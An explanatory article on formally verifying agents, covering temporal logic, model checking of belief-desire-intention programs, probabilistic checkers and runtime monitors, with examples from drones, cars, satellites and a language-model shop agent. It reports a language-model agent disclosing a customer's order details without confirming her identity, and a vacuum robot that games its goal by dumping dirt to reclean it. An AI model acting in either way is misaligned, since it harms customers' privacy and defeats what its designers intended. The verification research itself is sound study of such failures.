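# Verifying agents in changing environments with formal methods and simulated scenarios

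## What does it mean to verify an agent in a changing environment?

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, the software that flies a pilotless aircraft, and a language model that serves a shop's customers by calling the shop's software tools. An agent's environment is everything it acts on or observes, including people and other agents. Verifying an agent means checking that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what must or must not happen while the agent acts. Engineers either prove properties of a mathematical model of the agent or run the agent in simulated scenarios and check what it does.

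### The loop and the trace

In *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, Wooldridge and Ciancarini describe an agent as running an endless loop in which it observes its environment, updates its internal state, then selects and executes an action. The action alters the environment, so the agent's next observation depends partly on that action.

A trace is the time-ordered record of states and actions in one run of this loop. For a car, it might hold positions, speeds and brake commands at every tenth of a second. For language-model agents that call tools, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of each call's inputs and outputs, together with the state of the tools at that step. A specification sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines a property as a set of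 traces, and a program has the property if all of its traces belong to the set. If an agent can produce a thousand different traces and one of them falls outside the set, the agent lacks the property.

The phrase "agent model" can mean either a mathematical description of an agent, such as a diagram of states with arrows between them, or an AI model that acts as the agent, such as a neural network. Confusing the two leads to inflated claims, because a proof about the diagram applies to the running software only as far as the diagram describes it accurately.

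### Why a list of correct answers is not enough

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a tester can judge it by comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Wooldridge and Ciancarini point out that this style of programming assumes nothing relevant changes while the procedure runs, so the conditions that held at the start still hold at the end and the goal is still worth reaching. In a dynamic environment, both the conditions and the value of the goal may change while the agent is acting.

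Environments change on their own, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and they also react to the agent. In one of the test conversations that Kamath and colleagues use, the simulated customer wants a refund sent to the wrong account and is instructed to call a refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint, so what the agent hears next depends on what it said. The agent also sees only part of its environment. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey of 63 papers, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) mention sensor blind spots, sensors that interfere with one another, and moving objects whose future behaviour is unknown. They also found that some of the work they surveyed assumes a static environment that is known in advance.

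Listing the correct output for each message isn't enough to specify a customer-service agent. Suppose a customer named Sofia Li writes that she wants to return a digital camera, and gives her order number. The agent should open the order if it has already confirmed who she is, but not otherwise, so no single output is always correct for her message.

It is natural to specify which traces are acceptable. A list of correct outputs for each input could work in principle if each input were the whole history of the conversation. But the list would be endless, and its entries would depend on one another, because each action the agent takes changes which histories can arise later. The list would also be too restrictive. A car behind a slow lorry may brake or change lanes, and a good specification allows either while ruling out a collision.

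### Three requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. Its simplest statements, such as "the agent is reading customer data", are true or false at each moment of a trace. Longer statements combine these using "not" (¬), "implies" (→), and operators that refer to later moments. Three example requirements show most of what a reader needs to know.

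"The car always keeps a distance above 2.5 m" becomes

□ (distance > 2.5 m)

where □ means "now and at every later moment".

"Every request is eventually answered" becomes

□ (request → ◇ answer)

where ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The □ in front makes the rule apply to every request and not just to one that arrives at the start.

"No data access before authentication" becomes

¬access W authenticated

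where W, "weak until", means that the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or for ever if it never does.

Once one customer has authenticated, the authentication formula stays satisfied even if the agent then accesses data for a second customer who hasn't given a name. The rule must therefore apply afresh to each new customer: □ (new customer → (¬access W authenticated)). "Authenticated" also needs a precise definition. Kamath and colleagues wrote this rule for a simulated shop, and their version requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded, that the user it returned owns the order in question, and that the order exists. Without the ownership condition, a customer could prove her own identity and then read a stranger's order.

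Manna and Pnueli follow the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in dividing requirements into safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, and liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. The distance and authentication rules are safety properties, and the rule about answering requests is a liveness property. In testing, a finite stretch of trace can refute a safety property, because once the car has been at 2 m, nothing it does later can undo the violation. If a run may go on forever, no finite stretch can refute the liveness property, because the answer may still come.

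A specification usually needs both rules about what must never happen and rules about what must eventually happen. If the authentication rule were the only requirement, an agent that never opened any record would satisfy it. Manna and Pnueli give the example of programs that share a resource. If the specifier requires that no two programs use the resource at the same time but forgets to require that each gets a turn, a system that never lets any program use it meets the specification.

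Language-model agents mostly carry out tasks that end, so *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and interprets the formulas over finite traces. "Eventually" then means "before the run ends", and one finished run is enough to determine whether the agent answered.

### Verification and validation

People write the formula, and they may get it wrong. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They give the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

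An agent covered by such a theorem can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may poorly state what people wanted. Russell and colleagues illustrate a poor ψ with an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. The robot repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, meeting the requirement better each time. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

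No proof can close this gap, as they point out, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against. People can still look for flaws in the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats validation as checking whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society, and recommends attacking the specification to find loopholes, much as testers attack a finished system.

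Usage of "verification" and "validation" varies. *Algorithms for Validation*, a current textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" for all computational methods that examine how a safety-critical system behaves, many of which Russell and colleagues would count as verification.

### Model checking on five states

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a mathematical model for one that breaks a specification. The model below, of a customer-service agent and its customer, is very small so that the search is easy to follow.

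| State | What is happening | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent waits | A, B |
| B | A request has arrived; the customer's identity is unconfirmed | B, C, D |
| C | The customer is authenticated | D |
| D | The agent reads the order record | E |
| E | The agent sends its answer | A |

The step from B back to B stands for a failed identity lookup, after which the customer tries again. The step from B to D stands for an agent seeing an order number in the message and looking it up straight away.

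*Verifiable Autonomy*, by Fisher and Dennis, explains the standard method for checking a requirement against a model. The checker negates the requirement, builds a small machine that accepts exactly the traces that violate it, and looks for one that the model can produce. If there is none, the requirement holds.

For "no data access before authentication", a bad trace reaches D without passing through C. The search starts in A. From A the model can stay in A, which adds nothing new, or move to B. From B it can stay, move to C, or move to D. The checker doesn't need to explore the branch through C any further, because nothing after authentication can violate this formula. The move to D does violate it, so the checker stops and reports the path A, B, D as a counterexample, and the programmer can see which step is at fault.

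Suppose she deletes the step from B to D and runs the check again. The search visits A and B, drops the branch at C, and ends because there are no states left to explore, so the property holds. The repaired model still has infinitely many traces, since a customer can fail the lookup any number of times. A finite search can cover them all because they run through the same few states.

The liveness rule, that every request is eventually answered, fails even on the repaired model. The counterexample is the endless path A, B, B, B, ..., in which a customer never gives a valid name. The agent is not obviously at fault. The designer could change the agent so that it answers with a refusal after some number of attempts. Or she could prove the rule by adding an environment assumption that every customer eventually gives valid details. This assumption is the φ in Russell and colleagues' theorem, and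 the proof does not cover any customer who breaks it.

The trouble with the method is that each yes-or-no fact added to a model can double the number of states, so thirty such facts allow more than a billion. Fisher and Dennis describe a common way to reduce this work, which is to explore the model and the machine that recognizes bad traces side by side, without first building their full combination. When a model's steps have probabilities, probabilistic model checking computes how likely a breach is.

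### What a proof, a sample and a passed test can claim

A completed model check or other mathematical proof is the strongest grade of evidence. It covers every behaviour of the model, including those no tester would think to try, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model and its assumptions are accurate. The *Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but adds that the models and methods of 2025 did not allow such strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. For robots, Fisher and Dennis prove properties only of the part that makes high-level decisions. They verify what the system chooses to do given its beliefs, but not how that choice affects the world.

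A statistical bound from sampled runs is weaker than a formal proof but available for more systems. Lee and Kochenderfer note that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification and that real-world tests can be too dangerous during development, so researchers have turned to simulations that treat the system as a black box. Suppose a tester draws n scenarios randomly and independently, and the agent passes them all. If the agent's probability of failure per scenario is p, it had a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of doing so, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of scenarios. Showing a failure rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure.

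This bound holds only for the simulator and the distribution that the scenarios came from. If the distribution contains hardly any icy roads, the bound is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on ice. The bound also does not apply to falsification, a search through simulated runs for one that violates the specification. Falsification chooses scenarios deliberately, often using a robustness value that measures how close each trace came to a violation, so its runs are not a random sample.

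A single passed test shows that one trace met the specification. If the agent or the simulator behaves randomly, the same scenario may fail the next time. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that tests and simulations examine only part of a program's possible states and so cannot support reliable conclusions about the whole. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that testers can hardly identify every critical scenario beforehand. She also doubts that proofs before deployment suffice for agents that keep learning, and wants checks that continue while the agent runs.

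Tests have two advantages. They can run the actual software, whereas a proof may cover only a description of it, and a failed test is conclusive, although a passed one is not. The conversation with Sofia Li was a single test case, but it was enough to show that the agent lacked the property. The agent, which worked under DynaGuard, a program meant to hold agents to written policies, opened her order and disclosed the details without first confirming who she was.

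## How can an agent's decisions be checked against everything its environment might do?

The designer of the five-state model of the customer-service agent had to decide what the customer might do. Nobody can list with much confidence everything that might happen around a car on a motorway or an aircraft in shared airspace. One approach is to assume nothing about the environment and check that the agent decides correctly for any sensor input. Researchers have mostly done this for agents whose decisions are made by a separate program, written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans.

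These are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A belief is information the agent holds, which may be wrong. A desire, which programmers usually call a goal, is something the agent should bring about, and an intention is a goal for which it has chosen a plan. Webster, Cameron and colleagues point out in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that these words are metaphors. In the program, a belief is a database entry such as "altitude(1000)". A plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. When the trigger occurs (a new belief, for instance) and the guard is true, the agent carries out the body.

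A BDI program sits above an ordinary control system, such as an autopilot, which does the steering. Another component turns continuous sensor readings into the yes-or-no facts that the program reasons about. For example, a fuel pressure reading determines whether the program receives the fact "the thruster is broken."

### Running the program inside the checker

Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, is a model checker for BDI programs. It extends Java PathFinder, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed for ordinary Java programs. AJPF executes the agent's own code, which avoids the errors that translating the program into a diagram could introduce. It can do this because it runs the code on a modified Java virtual machine, which saves points in a run and returns to them later to try something different. However, Webster and colleagues say that program checkers such as AJPF can take hours or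 days, whereas ordinary model checkers take seconds.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe the method, which goes roughly as follows.

1. The engineer lists every observation that could reach the agent. She can often read these off the code that converts sensor data into beliefs. If other agents send messages, she reads the possible messages off their programs.
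2. She writes the property in temporal logic with some extra operators, among them B for "the agent believes", I for "the agent intends" and A for "the agent does".
3. AJPF runs the agent until it asks for observations. A stand-in environment then picks a set of observations at random. Where an ordinary run would follow one pick, AJPF opens a branch for every possible pick.
4. On each branch the agent reasons as it would in use: it updates its beliefs, selects a plan and acts. AJPF compares the branch with the property as it goes.
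5. When a branch arrives at a state that the search has already covered, AJPF goes back to the latest point with an untried choice. As with the five-state model, the search ends with a counterexample or with nothing left to explore.

Dennis and colleagues simplify the method by assuming that reasoning is instantaneous, so observations change only when the agent acts. The search therefore leaves out cases where an obstacle appears while the agent is still choosing a plan.

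### One braking rule

Consider a very small driver-assistance agent with one rule and two possible observations, "obstacle" and "accelerator" (the driver is pressing the accelerator). The rule is

+obstacle : {not accelerator} ← brake

It means that when the agent comes to believe there is an obstacle, and does not believe the driver is accelerating, it brakes. The programmer wants to prove that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it eventually brakes:

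□ (B obstacle → ◇ A brake)

In AJPF, "A brake" is true as long as the agent's most recent action was braking. The first time the agent asks for observations, the search splits into four branches.

| Observations | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing |
| Accelerator only | Nothing |
| Obstacle only | Brakes |
| Both | Nothing, because the guard is false |

On the fourth branch, the agent believes there is an obstacle and hasn't braked. It may still brake later, so the property could hold and AJPF continues. The same four choices come up again, and one of the paths repeats "both" forever. The agent never brakes on that path, so AJPF has a counterexample. Even if the driver lifted her foot while the obstacle stayed in view, the agent wouldn't brake, because the rule is triggered only by a new belief in an obstacle and the agent would already hold that belief.

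If the programmer deletes the guard, the agent brakes on both branches that contain an obstacle. It has only four possible sets of beliefs, and it either has braked or hasn't, so the search soon runs out of new states and ends. The property holds for every sequence of observations, including one in which the obstacle flickers in and out of view.

The result does not guarantee safe braking. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that brakes after the collision satisfies the formula. An agent with a dead camera also satisfies it, because it never believes there is an obstacle.

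### The cost of trying every combination

Each possible observation doubles the number of branches to search, just as each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states in a model. The cruise-control agent in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) can receive any combination of four observations, so the search splits sixteen ways each time the agent observes its environment. Ten observations would give 1,024 branches per reasoning step, and more than a million combinations over two steps. Many of these paths lead to the same state, which keeps the search finite, but the checker still has to run the agent's code to determine which ones do.

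Dennis and colleagues ran into this limit when checking a program that moves a satellite into position in a formation. When no thruster could fail, the check covered 33 states and took ten seconds on a laptop. When any of three thrusters could fail, a check of a different property covered 16,609 states and took an hour and 19 minutes. They also wanted to prove that the satellite would reach its position despite repairable failures. With three thrusters, the machine representing this property became too large to build in reasonable time, so they allowed only one thruster to break. They disclose this restriction, which means the proof doesn't cover a satellite with two broken thrusters.

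Model checking found cases that earlier tests of the satellite software had missed. Dennis and colleagues had already tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware faults, and on a physical test bed where they could push the satellites off course by hand. In one missed case, the agent received news of a broken thruster after it had already abandoned the manoeuvre. In another, the agent repaired a thruster and then received news that it was broken again. The researchers added new plans to handle such cases.

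Some of the combinations look absurd, such as the cruise-control check's case of a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. Dennis and colleagues are reluctant to dismiss such cases because a faulty sensor could report exactly that.

### What the agent decides and what then happens

The goal of a traditional safety proof is to establish □ ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this goal with □ B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Like Fisher and Dennis, they leave the effects of the agent's decisions to be checked by other methods.

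Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give two reasons for this choice. The first is practical. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to, but a BDI program has finitely many choices, and a computer can check them all. The second concerns responsibility. People consider someone's conduct safe if she took account of the information she had and competently chose the safest option she could see. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to judge agents the same way, and to distinguish an agent that causes harm because its beliefs were wrong from one that knew of the danger and acted anyway.

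They also compare the agent with a pilot. Regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume, without much further examination, that the pilot will try to keep it safe. With a BDI agent they could examine that assumption, because the agent's goals and plans can be read and checked. This seems an advantage over both human pilots and opaque software. But a pilot also has to pass an eyesight test and show that she can handle the aircraft, and a proof about the agent's beliefs doesn't cover either requirement.

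Fisher, Dennis and Webster cannot prove that the satellite stays on its path, since that would require very strong assumptions about space and the hardware. They can prove that whenever the satellite believes it is off its path, it eventually forms an intention to return. Somebody else must show that the sensors detect the drift and that the thrusters can correct it. In the terms of Russell and colleagues' general theorem, the requirement ψ is so weak that it needs hardly any assumption φ. The proof is therefore hard to undermine, but many accidents could still happen without contradicting it.

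Leaving the environment almost entirely out of the model also has engineering benefits. The model can't contain a hidden mistake about physics, and groups of agents become easier to handle. Dennis and colleagues check a search robot and a rubble-lifting robot separately, each against any messages it might receive, and then combine the results by assuming that every message arrives. The combined theorem depends on that assumption, and anyone who doubts the radio link can see where the proof uses it.

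### Twenty-three rules for a pilotless aircraft

Webster and colleagues applied the method to a larger program, the "Executive", which makes the high-level decisions for a simulated unmanned aircraft. It takes the aircraft through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the airport to taxiing at the destination, and repeatedly checks seven subsystems for updates, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge and a sensor for nearby aircraft.

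Of the twenty-three properties, eight came from the Rules of the Air, the British regulations for pilots. The other fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the things a competent pilot does that no rule mentions, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. Some were so obvious that nobody would write them down for a human, for example that the pilot should stop trying to complete a mission once it is complete.

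Turning a rule into a formula moved much of its content elsewhere. When two aircraft approach head-on, the regulations require each to turn right. The corresponding formula is

□ (B intruder → ◇ B emergency-avoidance)

which means that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruding aircraft, it eventually believes that it has entered the emergency-avoidance phase. There is no turn in the formula, to the right or otherwise. A separate route planner chooses the turn, and Webster and colleagues assume that it does so correctly. Two further rules about collisions have the same formula, because changing phase is all the Executive can do about any of them.

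One airmanship property failed. It required the Executive to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that it would never hold an old figure alongside a new one. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes. The Executive requested its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the answer at only two of them, so it could have approved a route based on an out-of-date figure. Webster and colleagues hadn't noticed this in simulated flights because they had always given the aircraft enough fuel. After they corrected the program, AJPF needed almost two hours to confirm that the property held, since showing that no path violates a property often takes much longer than finding one that does.

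For most of these checks the environment was implicit, consisting only of the signals that might reach the Executive, such as "an aircraft is approaching". An implicit environment contains no distances, so Webster and colleagues could not prove that the aircraft obeys the rule against flying within 500 feet of a person, vehicle or structure. They could prove only that the Executive takes avoiding action if its sensor warns of a breach.

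They therefore also built an explicit environment, with speeds, headings and positions, in which one intruding aircraft flies straight at the Executive's aircraft. The program that runs this environment gives the Executive the belief "separation unsafe" if and only if the modelled distance between the aircraft falls below 500 feet. Here, the formula □ ¬B (separation unsafe) therefore means that the modelled distance never falls below 500 feet. AJPF verified the formula for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

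An explicit environment can get the physics wrong, so Webster and colleagues compared theirs with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the two aircraft came no closer than 1,129 feet in the model but came within 820 feet in the simulator. The model let the aircraft change heading instantly, while in the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second. When the researchers put that rate into the model, the closest distance fell to 929 feet. They suspected that the remaining 109-foot difference came partly from the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they had left out. They then repeated the proof, and the 500-foot rule still held.

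Both errors made the aircraft look safer than it was. That didn't matter here, since even 820 feet is well above the limit, but a model that is out by 109 feet can't show that the aircraft always keeps 510 feet away. The comparison between the model and the simulator also covered only one encounter.

More physical detail doesn't always make a check more thorough. The implicit environment needs only one yes-or-no signal for "an aircraft is approaching", and AJPF tries both values wherever the signal could matter. In an explicit environment, the signal appears only if the modelled aircraft meet, so some of the Executive's plans may never run. Webster and colleagues recommend using several environments with different levels of detail.

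### Writing down what the environment may do

Dennis and colleagues show how to prove facts about the world from an agent's beliefs without building a physical model. Their search robot looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then add three premises: the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human doesn't move. From these, a logic prover derives that the robot will find the human. Without the last premise the proof fails, because the robot and the human could keep missing each other.

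These premises concern the yes-or-no facts that the agent receives. The system that Dinh and Holvoet verify in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* also includes the code that turns sensor readings into those facts, such as the thresholds that classify a battery level as "ok", "low" or "critical". The proof then accounts for any mistake in a threshold, and assumptions can be about heights and distances. The environment is still specified separately from the agent, as a list of temporal-logic formulas that together serve as the theorem's φ.

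Dinh and Holvoet tried this on a drone that inspects pylons. They wanted to prove properties such as that it lands only at its landing site. Their first attempts produced counterexamples involving situations they hadn't thought of, so they added assumptions until the properties held. The checks took a few seconds. If heights and distances are real numbers, their tool searches only for counterexamples up to a certain length and may miss longer ones. Using whole numbers within fixed limits can make the search complete, but it also makes the model coarser.

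With this method, the reader has to check the assumptions as carefully as the theorem. One assumption is that the drone's height falls to zero only when it carries out its landing action, which rules out a crash. A drone that loses power over a road breaks this assumption, so the theorem about landing sites doesn't apply.

An assumption can also be impossible to meet. To prove that the drone eventually visits all three inspection points, Dinh and Holvoet assume that from some moment on nothing blocks it. As printed, their formula requires that from that moment the drone is always getting closer to its next point and has always visited fewer than three points. No run that visits all three points can satisfy this. If distances are whole numbers, no run can satisfy it at all, because a whole-number distance can't keep shrinking for ever. A theorem with an impossible premise is true but useless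 to an engineer. Dinh and Holvoet probably meant that whenever the drone is heading for a point, it gets closer. An engineer can catch impossible assumptions by using the checker to test whether any run meets them.

In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues model an environment that can change independently of the agent. They describe it with a set of states and a rule that lists which states may follow each one. In every reasoning cycle, the environment moves to one of these next states, the agent observes the result, and then the agent takes one step. An action changes the environment but not the agent's beliefs. The agent learns whether the action worked only when it next observes the environment, and by then someone else may have undone it.

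Archibald and colleagues use the example of a drone that searches an area, parks in harsh weather and returns to base once it has found something. The property to check is that it never returns in harsh weather, and the first design violated it in two ways. In one, the weather turned harsh just after the drone had found an object, and it had no plan for waiting. In the other, the weather turned harsh earlier and the drone began to park, but an object came into view before it had finished. Its search goal then counted as achieved, so it dropped the parking plan and flew back to base. A tester might well have missed that sequence. After the researchers changed the goals, the property held, and the model grew from 167 states to 282. Neither design guaranteed that the drone would finish its mission, since there may be nothing to find, or the weather may turn harsh each time the drone is about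 to leave.

This check covers every environment that Archibald and colleagues' rule allows, although they describe it as checking all behaviours in all possible environments. In the drone example, harsh weather clears only after the drone has waited, so the check leaves out a storm that passes by itself while the drone is still parking. The drone also observes its whole environment correctly, and the framework doesn't yet support agents that see only part of it. The framework also doesn't show how likely a bad sequence is. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, adds probabilities for this purpose, such as the chance that an agent tries to open a door and fails.

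### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Assumptions allow stronger proofs with less computation. If the cruise-control engineer assumes that no driver presses both pedals at once, the check can skip four of the sixteen combinations. But the assumption can hide a fault. In a hypothetical example from Ferrando and colleagues, the system crashes whenever both pedals are down. The check skips those combinations, so the proof succeeds even though the system will crash if a driver presses both.

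Their remedy is to use the same environment model twice. The engineer writes her assumptions in a small language with three kinds of constraint. A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds, a "before" constraint fixes an order, and a "cause" constraint ties a belief to one of the agent's actions. A compiler turns these constraints into a description of all permitted sequences of events. Software uses this description to generate an environment for AJPF that contains only the permitted sequences. It also generates a runtime monitor, which checks the real or simulated system and raises an error at the first forbidden event.

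Because the monitor and the proof come from the same description, the monitor tests the assumptions that the proof relied on. It also needs little computation, since the work for each event doesn't grow as the run gets longer. If the monitor reports an error during testing, the engineer can correct her model and repeat the proof. After deployment, the monitor can respond to an error by handing control to a person or a failsafe system. Engineers now use runtime monitors on language-model agents too, though usually to check the agent's own behavior.

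One of the example constraints shows why this is useful. Under it, the car believes the driver is accelerating only when it also believes that accelerating is safe. Together with the pedal assumption, this constraint leaves ten of the sixteen combinations. But drivers do accelerate when it isn't safe, so a monitor would probably report a violation before long.

The monitor can detect observations that arrive in an unexpected pattern, but it cannot check whether they are true without an independent source of information. It receives the additions and removals of beliefs that the sensor software sends to the agent, together with the agent's actions. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports a clear road, the monitor gets the same false report and raises no alarm if the report fits the permitted sequences.

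### Different tools for different parts

Fisher, Dennis and Webster suggest verifying each layer of the system differently, using model checking for the high-level decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control, and real-world tests for the hardware.

Dennis and colleagues' work on cruise control combines two of these methods. Loos and colleagues had already studied the physics with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They derived a condition on the distance between two cars, given their speeds, braking power and reaction time, and proved that the cars never collide if the one behind accelerates only when the condition holds. Their very simple driver model had no goals and no road etiquette. Dennis and colleagues wrote a BDI driver that aims for the speed limit and, in a version with several lanes, keeps left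 except to overtake. They used AJPF to prove that the single-lane driver accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe.

KeYmaera would have been awkward to use for the driver's goals, and AJPF can't handle the equations of motion. Together the two proofs support the claim that the car doesn't hit the one in front, provided that the belief "safe" is true exactly when Loos and colleagues' condition holds. Neither proof covers that correspondence, which depends on the distance sensor and the code that evaluates the condition. Engineers have to check both by other means.

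Ferrando and colleagues made a similar division in a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. They used the model checker AJPF to verify the rover's decisions and a runtime monitor to check the assumptions about its surroundings. AJPF tried every permitted sequence of observations before the rover moved. The monitor checked only the sequence that occurred, but that sequence came from the simulator rather than from the engineers' model of it.

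## How are agents verified when their behaviour is random or learned?

The checks described so far find out whether something can happen but ignore how likely it is. This is too strict for many agents. A robot crossing a busy corridor could always bump into someone, so nobody can prove that it never will, but its owner would still like to know whether the chance is one in fifty or one in a million. Many agents also have no plans that an engineer can read, because a neural network makes their decisions. To verify such agents, researchers usually start with a model in which every step has a probability.

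### From a decision process to a chain

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Labels such as "goal" or "unsafe" mark the states that the specification mentions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses the simplest kind, which always picks the same action in the same state.

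Once the engineer fixes the policy, each state has only one action, with known probabilities of leading to each next state. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition between them, which researchers call the induced chain.

Suppose the corridor robot's policy is to cross quickly. Each attempt reaches the other side with probability 0.90, sends the robot back to the start with probability 0.08, and ends in a collision with probability 0.02. Let x be the chance that the robot ever collides. It can collide on this attempt, or it can return to the start and face the same chance x again:

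x = 0.02 + 0.08x

so x = 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The robot reaches the other side with probability 0.90/0.92, or about 97.8%.

The robot could also have a second, slower way to cross, which is half as likely to end in a collision but often fails to get the robot across.

| Action | Reaches the other side | Returns to the start | Collides | Chance of ever colliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.17% |
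| Slow | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.96% |

The slow crossing halves the risk of each attempt, but the robot makes nearly twice as many attempts, so the overall risk hardly changes. Checking only single steps would not reveal this.

A policy may also choose at random, as in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). The chain's probabilities then combine the policy's randomness with the environment's. If the robot tosses a coin before each attempt, it collides with probability 0.015 per attempt and returns with probability 0.285, so its overall risk of collision is 2.1%.

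If the environment is instead a worst-case opponent that picks the outcome of each attempt, it can cause a collision at once, so "the robot never collides" is false. It can also send the robot back for ever, so "the robot eventually gets across" is false too, whereas in the chain an endless series of returns has probability zero.

The probabilistic answer is more useful than a worst-case proof, but it relies on two assumptions that the proof doesn't need. The first is that the probabilities are accurate. If the true chance of a collision on each attempt is 0.04 and the chance of getting across is 0.88, the overall risk of a collision doubles to 4.3%. The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is just like the first. If the robot turned back because of a crowd and the crowd is still there, the second attempt is probably more dangerous.

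An engineer can combine the two approaches by assigning probabilities to what she can estimate and leaving the rest as open choices. The checker then computes the highest and lowest probability of an event, such as a collision, over all possible choices. The lowest collision probability is the best any policy can achieve if the robot makes the choices, while the highest is the worst a pedestrian can cause if the pedestrian makes them.

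### What a probabilistic model checker computes

PRISM and Storm are the best-known probabilistic model checkers. In PRISM's input language, an engineer describes a system with commands that each consist of a condition and some possible updates. With 0 for the start, 1 for the other side and 2 for a collision, the fast crossing is

[] s=0 → 0.90 : (s'=1) + 0.08 : (s'=0) + 0.02 : (s'=2)

and the question about collisions is P=? [F s=2], where F means "eventually". The tool finds the reachable states, sets up an equation like the one for x in each of them, and solves them together. For open choices, the engineer asks for Pmax or Pmin. Gross and Spieker point out that the highest probability of reaching a goal is also the value that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aims for, if the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and later rewards count in full. The engineer can therefore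 measure how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one.

Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, combine PRISM with MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents, to verify a car that looks for a parking space. A BDI program makes the car's decisions. Before the car drives, MCMAS checks whether the program's reasoning rules are inconsistent, meaning that they can make a statement both true and false, or unstable, meaning that the car could go on applying them without settling on a conclusion. The check covered 1,052,670 states in 0.038 seconds. It doesn't show that the rules are safe, so Al-Nuaimi and colleagues used a simple worst-case calculation of distances for that.

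PRISM runs while the car is driving. Every tenth of a second, the car's program writes small probabilistic models of the people and vehicles nearby. In one example, a pedestrian stops with probability 0.1, keeps to her lane with probability 0.6, and moves behind an oncoming car with probability 0.3. PRISM computes the highest probability of a collision, defined as coming within a metre, if the self-driving car keeps to its present plan. This was 0.252 for the pedestrian and 0.003 for the oncoming car. The two models had 1,238 and 659 states, and PRISM checked both in 0.055 seconds, fast enough for the car to compare plans before its next decision.

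The one-in-four risk is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to a plan that the car can still change, and a separate rule stops the car when anyone comes within three metres in front. A bigger worry is that the probabilities behind the figure may not match how the pedestrian really behaves, as Al-Nuaimi and colleagues acknowledge. The collision formula, as printed, also leaves out a pedestrian directly in front of the car, because it counts a collision only if the positions of the pedestrian and the car differ both lengthways and sideways. The true collision probability for this model may therefore be higher than 0.252.

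### When any number of agents may join

The car-park model contains one pedestrian and one other car, but in a real car park people come and go. Adding agents to the model soon becomes impractical, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) showed that for some systems it's enough to check a certain number of agents, called the cutoff. If the property holds with that many, it holds with any larger number.

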